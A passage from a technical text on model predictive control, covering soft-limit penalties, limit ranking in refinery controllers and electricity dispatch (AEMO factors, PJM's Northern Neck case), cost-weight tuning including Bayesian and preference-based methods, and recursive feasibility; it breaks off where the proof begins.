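How well a soft limit holds depends on its penalty. Suppose the objective is to minimize (*x* − 3)², which is smallest at *x* = 3, and a limit requires *x* to be at most 1. With a hard limit, the answer is *x* = 1.

A linear penalty charges a fixed amount for each unit of violation. With a slope of 2, the problem for *x* above 1 becomes:

minimize (*x* − 3)² + 2(*x* − 1)

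The derivative, 2(*x* − 3) + 2, is zero at *x* = 2, so the solution breaks the limit by 1. A steeper penalty moves the solution closer to the limit. A slope of 4 brings it to exactly 1, and any slope above 4 leaves it there. The threshold is 4 because the objective without the penalty improves at that rate as *x* rises past 1. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit, and the solution breaks the limit whenever the penalty's slope is lower than the shadow price.

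A quadratic penalty charges for the square of the violation. With a weight of 10 the problem is:

minimize (*x* − 3)² + 10(*x* − 1)²

The solution is *x* = 13/11, or about 1.18. The violation is 2 ÷ (1 + weight), so a larger weight shrinks it but never removes it. With a quadratic penalty, a tiny step over the limit adds almost no penalty, while the objective still improves at a rate of 4.

| Penalty | Solution | Violation |
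|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 |
| Linear, slope 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear, slope above 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadratic, weight 10 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| Quadratic, weight 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.002 |

Industrial controllers typically use the quadratic form. They let the plant exceed a soft limit slightly whenever the rest of the objective favors it, even if the plant could have stayed within the limit. An engineer can compensate by entering a stricter limit than the real one. In the example, a limit of 0.8 with a weight of 10 gives exactly *x* = 1. But the right margin depends on how strongly the objective favors exceeding the limit, which changes with prices and disturbances.

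Linear penalties have a similar weakness. A slope of 6 is enough in the example, but if the target moves from 3 to 5, the objective improves at a rate of 8 at the limit, so the same slope gives *x* = 2. To choose a slope that always works, the engineer has to know the highest shadow price the limit will ever have.

DMC-plus instead treats a soft CV limit as a temporary target. This target has almost no weight while the CV is well inside its range. When the controller predicts a violation, the weight rises sharply and the optimizer steers the CV back to the limit. Once the CV is back inside, the controller returns to the ordinary steady-state target.

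### Ranking the limits

Penalties become harder to set when two limits conflict. Suppose the heater's tubes must not exceed 600 degrees, and each unit of fuel raises their temperature by 10 degrees and the oil's by 5. The oil needs 10 units of fuel to reach its minimum of 350 degrees, but the tubes reach 600 with 9. With equal quadratic penalties on the two violations, the optimizer burns 9.2 units. The tubes then reach 602 degrees and the oil leaves at 346, so the heater breaks both limits.

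Qin and Badgwell regard this as the main defect of soft limits. Some limits matter much more than others. Overheated tubes can rupture, while cool oil only separates less well. Putting a higher weight on the tubes helps, and multiplying it by 100 cuts the excess to about 0.025 degrees. But a large controller needs weights that compare degrees with percentages of oxygen and tons per hour, and the same objective may also contain penalties for moving the MVs and for missing economic targets. Two Shell engineers, Prett and García, complained in 1988 that a designer who had to merge everything into a single function could not express what the plant required.

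Ranking is easier for the engineer, who only has to decide that the tube limit matters more than the oil limit. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) describes how the target optimizer in a refinery controller uses such a ranking. If the problem has no solution, the software removes the lowest-ranked CV and solves again, repeating this until a solution exists. The paper's example of a large controller, on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery, has 64 CVs but only 44 MVs and measured disturbances combined. This is workable because most CVs only have to stay within a range, and only some of them are close to a limit at any moment.

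Removing a limit entirely can lead the optimizer to violate it by more than necessary. If fuel costs money, the cheapest solution without the oil's minimum temperature may be to burn far less than 9 units and let the oil leave at 320 degrees. DMC-plus avoids this by solving a sequence of problems. It first does as well as it can on the highest-ranked CVs, then holds that result fixed and does the same for the next rank with whatever freedom remains. In the example it settles on 9 units of fuel, which keeps the tubes at 600 degrees and the oil at 345, as close to its minimum as the tubes allow. Engineers can also give several CVs the same rank so that they share the violation.

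The extra solutions take computing time at every interval. Ranking also rules out trades between ranks. If the only way to remove the last 0.1 degree of excess temperature from the tubes were to spoil ten lower-ranked products, a strictly ranked controller would spoil them, while a controller with well-chosen weights would accept the 0.1 degree. Engineers also have to choose the order in advance, for conflicts they may never have seen.

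Removing limits can also make a controller's behavior change abruptly. The controller drops a controlled variable from the problem when a disturbance is slightly too large for the plant to absorb, then restores it a minute later when the disturbance is slightly smaller. Each change can expose a badly conditioned part of the gain matrix.

Products mix the two approaches. The controller HIECON, for example, ranks the CVs as a group above the MVs. It first finds the moves that bring the CVs closest to their targets, then adjusts the MVs toward their own best values only as far as it can without changing the CVs' predicted paths. It therefore needs no weights to trade the CVs off against the MVs, but it still needs weights to trade the CVs off against each other.

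### Penalty prices in electricity dispatch

Refineries seldom publish their penalties and rankings, but some electricity grid operators do. Every few minutes, a grid operator's computer calculates how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost, given the prices that generators have offered and the limits of the transmission lines.

Some grid operators, including California's, plan several intervals at once and make only the first one binding. Suppose one power station is cheap and flexible but can supply at most 100 megawatts. A second station costs more and can raise its output by only 10 megawatts per interval. Demand is 100 megawatts now and in the next interval, then jumps to 120. A program that optimizes one interval at a time leaves the second station idle until the jump, when it can supply only 10 of the 20 extra megawatts needed. A program that optimizes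 all three intervals together starts the second station one interval before the jump and turns the first down to 90, so the second can supply all 20 when demand rises.

| Interval | Demand (MW) | Cheap station (MW) | Slow station (MW) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | Binding |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 10 | Advisory |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 20 | Advisory |

The operator sends out only the instructions for interval 1. Five minutes later the program solves the problem again with a new demand forecast, and if the jump is no longer in it, the slow station doesn't have to start. This is the same receding-horizon method that MPC uses to control valves.

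The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) dispatches one five-minute interval at a time, but it has to resolve conflicts between limits just as a refinery controller does. Its dispatch program is a linear program with linear penalties. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) expresses each penalty as a multiple of the market price cap, the highest price that a generator may charge. Breaking a limit costs:

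penalty factor × price cap × megawatts of violation

Some of the factors that took effect in February 2024 were:

| Limit | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| How fast a generator can change its output | 1,155 |
| Network limits that protect equipment | 360 |
| Supply must meet demand | 150 |
| Stability limits for secure operation | 35 |
| Thermal limits for secure operation | 30 |
| Requirements for reserves that steady the grid's frequency | 4 to 10 |

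If the limits conflict, the program first runs short of reserves, then loads lines beyond their secure limits, and then cuts off customers. It will cut off customers before it exceeds the limits that protect equipment. It relaxes thermal limits before stability limits because a line usually takes well over five minutes to overheat.

The price cap helps AEMO choose a slope. No generator can charge more than the cap, so AEMO knows the most that a megawatt of generation can cost. It sets these penalties above the cap so that the program uses every available generator before it breaks a limit. For a power line, a penalty just above the cap would be too low, because an extra megawatt from a distant generator may take only a tenth of a megawatt off the line. Relieving the line by one megawatt then costs ten times the generator's price. With a penalty of 30 times the cap, the program will use even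 the most expensive generator as long as each of its megawatts relieves the line by more than about a thirtieth of a megawatt.

AEMO says these weights are meant to break limits "in a pre-defined priority order", and much of the schedule deals with ways that order could fail. The penalties add up, so several unimportant limits together can outweigh an important one. AEMO wants the program to break all five kinds of reserve requirement before it cuts off customers, even when the shortfall involves four generating units. The five reserve factors are 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, which sum to 37. For four units the total is 148, just below the factor of 150 that AEMO set for meeting demand. A fifth unit would bring the total to 185, and the program could then cut off customers to save reserves.

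In one place AEMO knowingly accepts that the order may fail. Its factors for certain emergency restrictions on generators run from 12 to 25, which is more than the factor for any single reserve requirement but less than the sum of all five. AEMO explains that it ignored the combined effect to keep the factors small, and that the restrictions are rare and unlikely to conflict with reserves. Factors have to stay small because each new level must exceed the sum of the levels below it, so they grow quickly. The schedule already includes a penalty of 0.0001, less than a ten-millionth of the largest. Qin and Badgwell warn that in MPC, too, weights on very different scales can make the solution numerically unreliable.

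Even the limits AEMO calls "hard" have penalties. AEMO gives the program two limits for reducing the flow on a line before a planned outage. One requires a fast reduction but has a penalty factor of at most 1, so the program can exceed it when meeting it would make prices jump. The other allows a slower reduction and has a factor of 26, which is meant to ensure the flow comes down in time whatever the price. In a refinery controller, the second would count as a soft limit with a high penalty.

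AEMO continues to revise the penalties. WattClarity's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025) reproduces a notice of changes that took effect on September 19, 2025. In December 2025, AEMO also corrected two penalties in the separate dispatch program for Western Australia. Its *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists these corrections among changes needed to keep the power system secure and reliable.

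Nobody pays the penalty in a refinery controller, but in an electricity market it can end up in the price of power, because the program also calculates what one more megawatt would cost at each location. To prevent this, according to AEMO's *Policy and process documentation*, when a solution breaks a limit, AEMO relaxes that limit enough to make the problem solvable and runs the program again, which removes the penalty from the price.

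### The $2,000 penalty on the Northern Neck

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., did the opposite. Its default penalty for overloading a line was $2,000 per megawatt-hour in the real-time market. In the court ruling *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Millett (2023) recounts that PJM did not let this penalty set prices until 2019. PJM changed its rules after the federal regulator, FERC, told grid operators to publish their penalties and specify when these could set the price. A high price at a congested spot was meant to show investors where the grid needed new power stations or lines.

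The Northern Neck is a peninsula in Virginia with three transmission lines. On January 5, 2022, PJM took one of them out of service for a rebuild that it expected to last until about December 2023. The other two could not always carry enough power, and PJM could call on only one set of small gas turbines there. PJM's *Proposed Amendment to the Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor* (2022) describes a typical winter day. In the early morning, the turbines were all running and a line was still over its limit, so the penalty set the congestion price at $2,000. After sunrise, local solar panels reduced the load on the lines and the congestion disappeared, so the price swung between $2,000 and almost nothing day after day.

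The penalty had no effect on how the turbines ran, because they were already at full output. A penalty of $5,000 would have produced the same dispatch and a higher price. Customers did not respond either. The peninsula had 0.1 megawatts of demand registered to switch off in an emergency, and PJM estimated that relieving the line would take more than a thousand times as much. Investors had little reason to build a power station there, since it would probably not be ready before the line was back. If it did relieve the congestion, it would end the high prices meant to pay for it.

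PJM estimated the effect of the rule before adopting it. Using data from 2017, it found that the penalty would have applied to about 8% of congestion cases and added $13.5 million to the year's payments, an increase it called negligible. Millett notes that on the Northern Neck, the penalty applied in 8% of all five-minute intervals over 14 days, including those without congestion, for a total of about 27 hours. The 2017 data fairly represented the whole grid in an ordinary year, but was a poor guide to a single peninsula that had lost a line.

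PJM's rules allowed it to lower the penalty only when enough cheaper relief was available, and here there was none. On January 31 it instead asked FERC for permission to raise the line's limit inside the dispatch program, just far enough for the turbines' own offers to set the price. Suppose the limit is 100 megawatts and the flow is 105 with every turbine running. If the program uses a limit of 105, it no longer registers a violation, and the price falls from the penalty to what the turbines charge. PJM stressed that the change would not affect how its staff operated the actual line. The method is much the same as AEMO's second run, but PJM wanted it for one place and a limited time.

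FERC agreed on February 18, over the objection of one commissioner. In *Commissioner James Danly Statement*, Danly (2022) defended the $2,000 price as a deliberate signal of what power is worth when a line's overload cannot be resolved. Citadel, a trading firm, challenged the decision in court. Such firms can buy contracts that pay out when lines are congested. Citadel argued that the market might still respond and that FERC had not shown how much consumers were losing. In July 2023 a majority of the court upheld the decision. Judge Millett described the penalty as "all pain and no gain" for the Northern Neck.

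By then, events had partly supported the dissent. In a second statement, in May 2022, Danly pointed out that there had been no congestion since March 15 and that the local utility had upgraded one of the remaining lines, a solution that FERC had dismissed in February as too speculative. The upgrade probably doesn't explain all of this, because the work began on March 28, almost two weeks after the congestion stopped, and ended on April 26. PJM attributed the change partly to milder weather. But congestion stayed lower after the work, even with the original line out of service again. While the penalty was still setting prices, the utility had also proposed speeding up the upgrade, though it is unclear whether the prices or the complaints about them prompted this.

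Afterward, PJM wanted a more general power to adjust the penalty. In November 2022, two PJM staff members told a committee of market participants that PJM still had little ability to change the default penalty when a long-term solution was already under construction (Kenney and Shah, 2022). In PJM's market rules, the exception that FERC had approved is a separate paragraph of the section *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, and it will end when the one power line named there is rebuilt.

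## Setting the cost weights and economic targets

Even when a controller can respect every limit, it usually has many plans to choose from, and the cost weights determine which one it follows. Qin and Badgwell list the aims of an industrial controller in order of importance. It should prevent violations of limits, bring the CVs to their best steady values, bring the MVs to theirs with any freedom that remains, avoid moving the MVs too much, and keep control of as much of the plant as possible when sensors or valves fail. Written out with its two horizons, the objective function for one CV and one MV has a term for each of these aims except the last:

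*J* = Σ<sub>*j*=1…*P*</sub> [*Q*(*y<sub>j</sub>* − *r<sub>j</sub>*)² + *T s<sub>j</sub>*²] + Σ<sub>*j*=0…*M*−1</sub> [*R*(*u<sub>j</sub>* − *u*<sub>s</sub>)² + *S*(Δ*u<sub>j</sub>*)²]

Here *y<sub>j</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>* are the predicted CV and the planned MV, *r<sub>j</sub>* and *u*<sub>s</sub> are their targets, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is any overshoot of the CV's limits. *P* and *M* are the prediction and control horizons, counted in intervals. If there are several variables, each has its own weights.

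At the heater, a larger *Q* makes the controller change the fuel more to keep the oil at its target temperature. *T* sets the penalty for crossing a soft limit. *S* penalizes changes in fuel, and because this penalty disappears once the fuel stops changing, *S* affects how quickly the heater settles but not the temperature it settles at. *R* penalizes the fuel for as long as it is away from its economic target, so a large *R* can leave the oil permanently short of its target temperature.

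Products apply these weights differently. DMC-plus applies *R* only to the last planned move, which pulls the end of the plan toward the economic target without penalizing earlier moves. If the plan still ends far from that target, the controller switches itself off. Process Perfecter increases *Q* along the horizon, which penalizes early errors less than late ones and makes the MVs move more smoothly.

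Some products have no movement cost. HIECON instead draws a smooth path from the CV's present value to its target and penalizes any departure from it. This slows the controller down, but it can also make the controller work against a helpful disturbance. Suppose the oil is 10 degrees too cold and the path calls for it to be 5 degrees too cold ten minutes later. If warmer feed leaves the oil only 2 degrees too cold by then, the controller cuts the fuel to return the oil to the path. Honeywell's controller avoids this with a funnel that narrows toward the CV's permitted range. As long as the CV stays inside the funnel, the controller takes no action, however quickly the CV recovers.

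### How the movement weight works

The effect of the movement weight is easiest to see in a plant that responds fully within one interval. Let *K* be the gain, *e* the distance of the CV from its target, *m* the move and *w* the movement weight, with a weight of 1 on the CV's error. The controller then solves:

minimize (*e* − *K m*)² + *w m*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*m* = *K e* ÷ (*K*² + *w*)

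With *K* = 2 and *e* = 10, a weight of 0 gives a move of 5, which removes the whole error. A weight of 4 gives a move of 2.5 and removes half of the error. A weight of 36 gives a move of 0.5 and removes a tenth. The controller solves the problem again at every interval, so it removes the same share of whatever error is left. To remove 90% of the original error, it needs 4 intervals with a weight of 4 and 22 with a weight of 36.

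The formula also shows why the right weight is hard to guess. The effect of *w* depends on its size relative to *K*². Doubling the weight from 0.04 to 0.08 changes the move only from 4.95 to 4.90, so an engineer who adjusts the weight in small steps may see no effect. The gain *K* also depends on the units. If someone records the fuel in units one-tenth as large, *K* falls from 2 to 0.2, and the weight must fall from 4 to 0.04 to produce the same behavior.

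Forbes and colleagues show the same difficulty in a generic example with one MV and one CV. They try movement weights of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each produces a different kind of response. After ruling out the two most aggressive settings, an engineer still has to pick a value between 10 and 1,000, which they say leads to much trial and error. A real controller has a movement weight for every MV and other settings as well, and they report that even experts can struggle to find a good combination.

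One set of cost weights may not be enough. A paper machine, for example, responds differently when it makes heavy paper than when it makes light paper. Engineers therefore group the paper grades by heaviness and tune the controller for a representative grade in each group. When production moves to a different group, the controller switches to that group's model and cost weights.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), which includes automatic tuning of several simulated MPC controllers, uses this to shorten the search. For a chemical reactor, it fixes the weight on one concentration at 100 and searches only for the other weights. The search range for the movement weight is still wide, from 0.00001 to 0.1.

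### Choosing starting values

Engineers rarely set the weights from scratch. Liu and Sharma, in *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, a guide to Aspen Technology's software, suggest a movement weight of 0.1 for the setpoint of a flow, 0.2 for a temperature, and 0.4 for a pressure or a feed rate, which should change slowly. They then adjust these values based on the plant test results, how well the PID loop follows its setpoint, how fast the disturbances are, and which settings worked on similar controllers.

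For the CVs, the engineer enters an "equal concern error" instead of a weight. This is the size of error in each CV that would worry the engineer equally. Liu and Sharma take a tenth of each CV's permitted range as an example. For a reactor that makes a plastic, this makes an error of 3 kilograms an hour in production as serious as an error of 3 degrees in temperature, 100 units of molecular weight, or 0.005 in the share of one ingredient. An engineer can discuss these numbers with an operator much more easily than a weight in inverse square degrees. A smaller equal concern error makes the controller hold that CV more tightly, but the controller then holds the other CVs less tightly and moves the MVs more.

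Liu and Sharma find movement weights the most direct way to change a controller's behavior. Equal concern errors have an effect only within a fairly narrow range, and the results can be unpredictable when one disturbance affects several CVs. Many vendors provide default settings, or a single setting that adjusts several weights together. For example, Honeywell's users specify how fast a CV should return to its range compared with its natural response time.

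### Prices in the target optimizer

The economic targets come from the target optimizer, which needs a price for each MV. Liu and Sharma calculate it as follows:

price of an MV = cost of one more unit of it − gain × value of the product

The gain here is the extra product from one more unit of the MV. The optimizer minimizes the sum of each MV's price times its change, so it tends to raise MVs with negative prices and lower those with positive ones.

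Suppose one more unit of fuel costs $3 and lets the heater process an extra half barrel of oil, and each barrel earns a margin of $10. The price is 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −$2, so the optimizer raises the fuel. If the margin falls to $5, the price becomes +$0.50 and the optimizer lowers the fuel. An error in the model can have the same effect. If the model has a gain of 0.2 barrels per unit of fuel instead of the true 0.5, and the margin is still $10, the price is +$1 and the optimizer cuts fuel that would have earned money. Elnawawi and colleagues stress that engineers must keep the prices up to date as the plant's flows of material change.

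A small change in prices can cause a large change in targets. Many target optimizers are linear programs, whose best solution lies at a corner of the region that the limits allow. Suppose a plant can process up to 8 tons an hour of each of two feeds, but no more than 10 tons in total. With profits per ton of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the optimizer solves:

maximize *p*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>, with *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 10 and each feed between 0 and 8

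| Profit per ton (*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>) | Best feeds (*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>) | Profit | Profit if the feeds stay at (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.90 | 8, 2 | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| 0.99, 1.00 | 2, 8 | 9.98 | 9.92 |
| 0.90, 1.00 | 2, 8 | 9.80 | 9.20 |

In the middle row, the optimizer changes each feed by 6 tons an hour to earn 0.6% more. Disturbing the plant could easily cost more than that, but a linear program with only these prices doesn't include that cost.

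The direction an MV moves depends on the limits as well as the sign of its price. If the total capacity in the example falls from 10 tons to 8, the best feeds at the first set of prices are 8 and 0, so the optimizer shuts off the second feed even though every ton of it is profitable. Elnawawi and colleagues illustrate a similar case in which a tighter limit on one CV reverses the best direction for an MV. In a real plant, such a reversal could mean cutting the feed or using more steam.

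Prices may stay the same for days, but the optimizer runs every minute, and each time noise and model errors slightly shift the predicted distance to the limits. Qin and Badgwell warn that a linear program's targets can therefore bounce around and spoil control of the plant. The bouncing is also hard to diagnose because it has many possible causes, among which Elnawawi and colleagues list model errors, a badly conditioned gain matrix, forgotten limits and faulty instruments.

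One remedy is to make the target optimizer quadratic, as several vendors do. In the example, an engineer could add a penalty of 0.025 times the square of each feed's distance from 5 tons. The best feeds are then 6 and 4 tons at the first set of prices and 4 and 6 tons when the prices are reversed, so each feed moves by 2 tons instead of 6. But the plant earns 9.6 instead of 9.8, and it loses this 2% even when prices are steady.

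Engineers can also filter the measurements heavily or penalize changes to the targets, but both slow the controller's response to real disturbances. A filter that gives each new measurement a weight of 20% takes 11 minutes to register 90% of a sudden change. Kassmann, Badgwell and Hawkins proposed in 2000 to include the model's uncertainty in the target calculation, but no vendor had adopted this by the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey.

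### One objective or several

Prett and García objected to merging every aim into one function. Doing so can cause trouble even when the weights are well chosen, because a plant's requirements often have an order of priority. An engineer may want the product to meet its specification first, and the plant to save fuel only if there is freedom left. A weighted sum trades the two against each other even when the plant could meet the specification completely.

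Take a CV equal to 2*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>, with a target of 10. The economic targets for the MVs are 3 and 1, which would put the CV at only 7. With equal weights, the controller solves:

minimize (10 − 2*u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub>)² + (*u*<sub>1</sub> − 3)² + (*u*<sub>2</sub> − 1)²

The solution is *u*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = 1.5, which leaves the CV at 9.5. A controller that solves two problems in order first finds every combination that puts the CV at exactly 10. It then picks *u*<sub>1</sub> = 4.2 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = 1.6, the combination closest to the economic targets.

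In a small example, a single function with a weight of 0.01 on the MVs also brings the CV to 9.99, but in a large controller a weight small enough for one CV may be too large for another. HIECON avoids choosing this weight by solving for the CVs first. It also saves computing time by planning only one move for each MV. Qin and Badgwell note that this sacrifices some performance, though it is hard to tell how much.

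Aspen Technology's DMC3 controller combines the two approaches. Engineers give each CV limit a rank, and the target optimizer satisfies the limits with the lowest numbers first. Liu and Sharma pass on these suggested ranks:

| Type of limit | Rank |
|---|---|
| Safety and environment, such as the temperature of a heater's tubes | 1–99 |
| Levels and other CVs that keep rising or falling if flows do not balance | 100–199 |
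| Conditions that keep the model valid, such as valve positions | 200–299 |
| Product quality | 300–399 |
| Economic targets with no firm limit | 1000 |

The ranks determine only where the plant should settle. On the way there, the controller still uses equal concern errors and movement weights to trade one variable against another.

Some researchers instead put the economics directly into the controller's main objective, an approach called economic MPC. One advantage is that the controller has no separate target optimizer, which might set a steady state that the plant cannot reach from its current state. However, the combined problem is harder to solve, and Forbes and colleagues knew of few applications in 2015.

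### Checking the weights

Before commissioning, engineers run simulations that test the weights as well as the model. Simulating with deliberately wrong gains is especially useful, because a weight that looks best with a perfect model can be dangerous with a wrong one. In the one-variable example, the model's gain is 2 and the initial error is 10. The table shows the error left after one move if the plant's gain differs from the model's.

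| Movement weight | Plant gain 1 | Plant gain 2 | Plant gain 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5 | −5 |
| 36 | 9.5 | 9 | 7 |

With a weight of 0 and a plant gain of 6, the controller overshoots by 20, then by 40 in the other direction, and the error keeps doubling. With a weight of 4, the error halves each time, even though the model is wrong by a factor of three. In this example the controller is stable as long as the plant's gain is positive and less than 4 + *w*. A larger weight therefore allows a larger model error but makes the controller slower when the model is right.

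In the 2003 survey, only Honeywell's product balanced performance against safety automatically. Engineers entered the model's uncertainty, and the software chose the settings that performed best in the worst case. Users of the other products relied on simulation, and Qin and Badgwell found that they generally had no clear idea how much performance they were giving up for safety. By 2015, almost every package estimated its model's uncertainty, but according to Forbes and colleagues, the controllers did not explicitly use the estimates. An engineer who doubted a model could slow down the variables it affected or leave the model out.

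Prices need a separate check. During commissioning, engineers write down which MV should normally control each important CV. For example, the steam flow to a heat exchanger should control the temperature of the fluid it heats. Engineers can then compare this list with the optimizer's solution. If an MV moves in an unexpected direction, they look for a wrong price, gain or limit.

Engineers refine the weights again after they switch the controller on, and later change movement weights and prices as needed. In 2015, Forbes and colleagues knew of no method that made these later changes automatically on a running controller. After a few years it also becomes difficult to judge whether the weights are still good, because the plant has changed and its performance before the controller was installed is no longer a fair comparison.

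### Automatic tuning

Bayesian optimization automates the trial and error. The software tries a set of weights, scores the result, and fits a statistical model to estimate the scores of untried weights. It then tries a set whose estimated score is either promising or very uncertain. *PRISM* (2026) applies this to a two-armed robot. Each trial is an attempt at a whole task, and its score combines a cost at every step with a final cost that depends on whether the robot succeeded. According to *PRISM*, automation is useful because hand-tuning takes a lot of labor and the resulting weights often fail when the robot starts from a different position.

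The gains over an initial guess can be large. *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that traces a hexagon. In 200 trials, a version of Bayesian optimization designed for many parameters cut the cost from 2.677 to 0.23, while the ordinary version reached 0.703. In *TurboMPC* (2026), a real car raced significantly faster with weights tuned over more than 256 simulated trials than with hand-tuned ones. The search also revealed that the hand-tuned controller followed its reference plan too closely, braking at every turn even when the car could have gone faster.

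These results are hard to transfer to a refinery. The heater takes about 80 minutes to settle, so 200 trials on the real equipment would take 11 days, and some would go badly. When *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) applied the method to a different type of controller, unstable behavior was frequent between the 17th and 24th trials. By the 32nd trial, the search had found settings that lowered the cost function by about 7% compared with the hand-tuned ones. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) started from settings that already worked and improved two small machines within 20 experiments, or 10 to 15 minutes. A refinery column responds much more slowly than those machines.

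Tuning in simulation avoids the risk, but if the simulated plant is identical to the controller's model, the search won't account for model errors. In the one-variable example, it would choose a movement weight of 0, which removes the error in one step in simulation but makes a plant with a gain of 6 unstable. *TurboMPC* fixed the weights on the controls' rate of change to keep the inputs smooth, and searched only for the other weights.

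The search also needs a formula for good performance. An operator's idea of a smooth recovery is harder to measure than lap time. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that in some applications engineers just end up tuning the scoring formula instead of the controller. Some researchers have therefore tried to obtain the objective from people more directly. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) mentions work in which small language models wrote MPC cost functions from goals in plain language. The models controlled several simulated systems much more successfully when they also assessed their own results.

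Another approach is to show a person two recordings of the plant and ask which is better. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, fit the weights to such answers. If *J*(*A*) is the cost of recording *A* under the current weights, the probability that the person prefers *A* to *B* is:

1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>*J*(*A*) − *J*(*B*)</sup>)

The software adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the answers as well as possible, and the controller then minimizes the fitted *J*. Developers of language models use similar comparisons to fit their models to users' preferences.

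Krupa and colleagues tested this on a simulation of three masses connected by springs. They used a formula with hidden weights, instead of a person, to choose between the recordings. A controller with those hidden weights would have an average cost of 1 in the table.

| Comparisons | Choices predicted correctly | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
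| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Predicting the judge's choices was easier than controlling the masses well. Random weights correctly predicted more than four in five choices, yet the controller that used them had a control cost almost twice the ideal. The test was also favorable because the judge was perfectly consistent and the fitted objective had the same mathematical form as the hidden one. Krupa and colleagues caution that with a more general objective, such as a neural network, their controller does not guarantee stability.

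Few operators would sit through hundreds of comparisons. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods that reduce the number by choosing which pairs to show. The first favors pairs where the predicted probability that the judge prefers one recording over the other is close to 50%, because those answers are the least certain. Nearly identical recordings also have a probability close to 50% but teach the software little, so the method multiplies the uncertainty by a measure of how much the two recordings differ from each other and from earlier pairs. The second method creates new recordings with the latest version of the controller and compares them with those of older controllers. In simulations with oscillating masses, both methods matched the judge's preferences after fewer comparisons than random selection.

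## Proving that a permitted move will always exist

The weights in the objective function help the optimizer choose among the plans that the limits allow, but they cannot ensure that such a plan will exist a minute later. A controller's own moves can bring the plant to a state from which every further move breaks a limit. Recursive feasibility rules this out by guaranteeing that if the optimization problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

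The guarantee that a permitted move will always exist is separate from stability and optimality. A stable controller brings the plant back to its target after a disturbance, and small disturbances cause only small deviations on the way. An optimal plan has the lowest cost of all permitted plans over the horizon. A controller can stay within its limits forever without approaching its target. It can also follow an optimal plan at every step and still run out of permitted moves.

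### How a controller runs out of moves

Consider a plant with one state, *x*, and one input, *u*:

next *x* = 2*x* + *u*, with *u* between −1 and 1 and *x* between −4 and 4

The target is *x* = 0. The plant is unstable because any deviation from 0 doubles at each interval unless the controller corrects it. Some chemical reactors behave similarly, since heat speeds up the reaction that produces it. Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers* describes a reactor with a steady state at a middle temperature. The slightest deviation from that state sends the reactor to a hotter or cooler steady state.

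Suppose a controller looks one step ahead and starts at *x* = 1.5. Every input is permitted, because the next state will be between 2 and 4, within the limit. Even the strongest correction, *u* = −1, moves the state to 2. The lowest state it can reach from there is 3. From 3 the lowest is 5, which is over the limit, so the optimization problem has no solution once the state reaches 3.

With a three-step horizon, the problem has no solution at the start, because the best path from 1.5 goes to 2, 3 and then 5, which is past the limit of 4. This earlier warning gives the operator more time, but the controller still can't keep the plant within its limits. From any state above 1, the distance between *x* and 1 doubles at every step even under the strongest correction, so *x* eventually passes 4. At exactly 1, an input of −1 holds the state there. The same is true below zero with the signs reversed,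 so the largest set of states from which the controller can keep the plant within its limits forever runs from −1 to 1.

A longer horizon reveals a coming failure earlier but never rules it out. With a horizon of *N* steps, the optimization problem has a solution for positive states up to 1 + 3/2<sup>*N*</sup>, which is 2.5 for one step, 1.375 for three and about 1.003 for ten. A state between 1 and this bound passes the check, but the controller later reaches a state for which the problem has no solution.

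Starting inside the safe set is not enough either. Suppose a controller with a three-step horizon minimizes its effort, the sum of *u*², and starts at 0.3. It makes no move at first, because the predicted states of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 are all within the limit. The state then goes to 0.6, 1.05, 1.26 and 1.52, and at 1.52 no permitted plan remains, even though each earlier plan was optimal when the controller made it.

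The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* show the same kind of failure in a system with two states and input limits that are too tight. Similarly, if a driver plans 20 meters ahead but needs 50 to stop, every plan looks acceptable until a wall comes into view.

### Where the plan has to end

The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a region from which the controller can respect the limits for ever. Every plan would have to end at a standstill for the car, and between −1 and 1 in the example. Each state in the set must have a permitted input that keeps the next state in the set, a property that theorists call control invariance.

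The smallest terminal set in the example is the target itself, but it excludes many starting states. To reach 0 in one step, the controller must start within 0.5 of it. With two steps it can start within 0.75, and with three within 0.875. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) therefore recommends a large terminal set. With the largest terminal set, the example has a solution for every state from −1 to 1, whatever the horizon.

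The proof of recursive feasibility then builds a new plan out of the old one:

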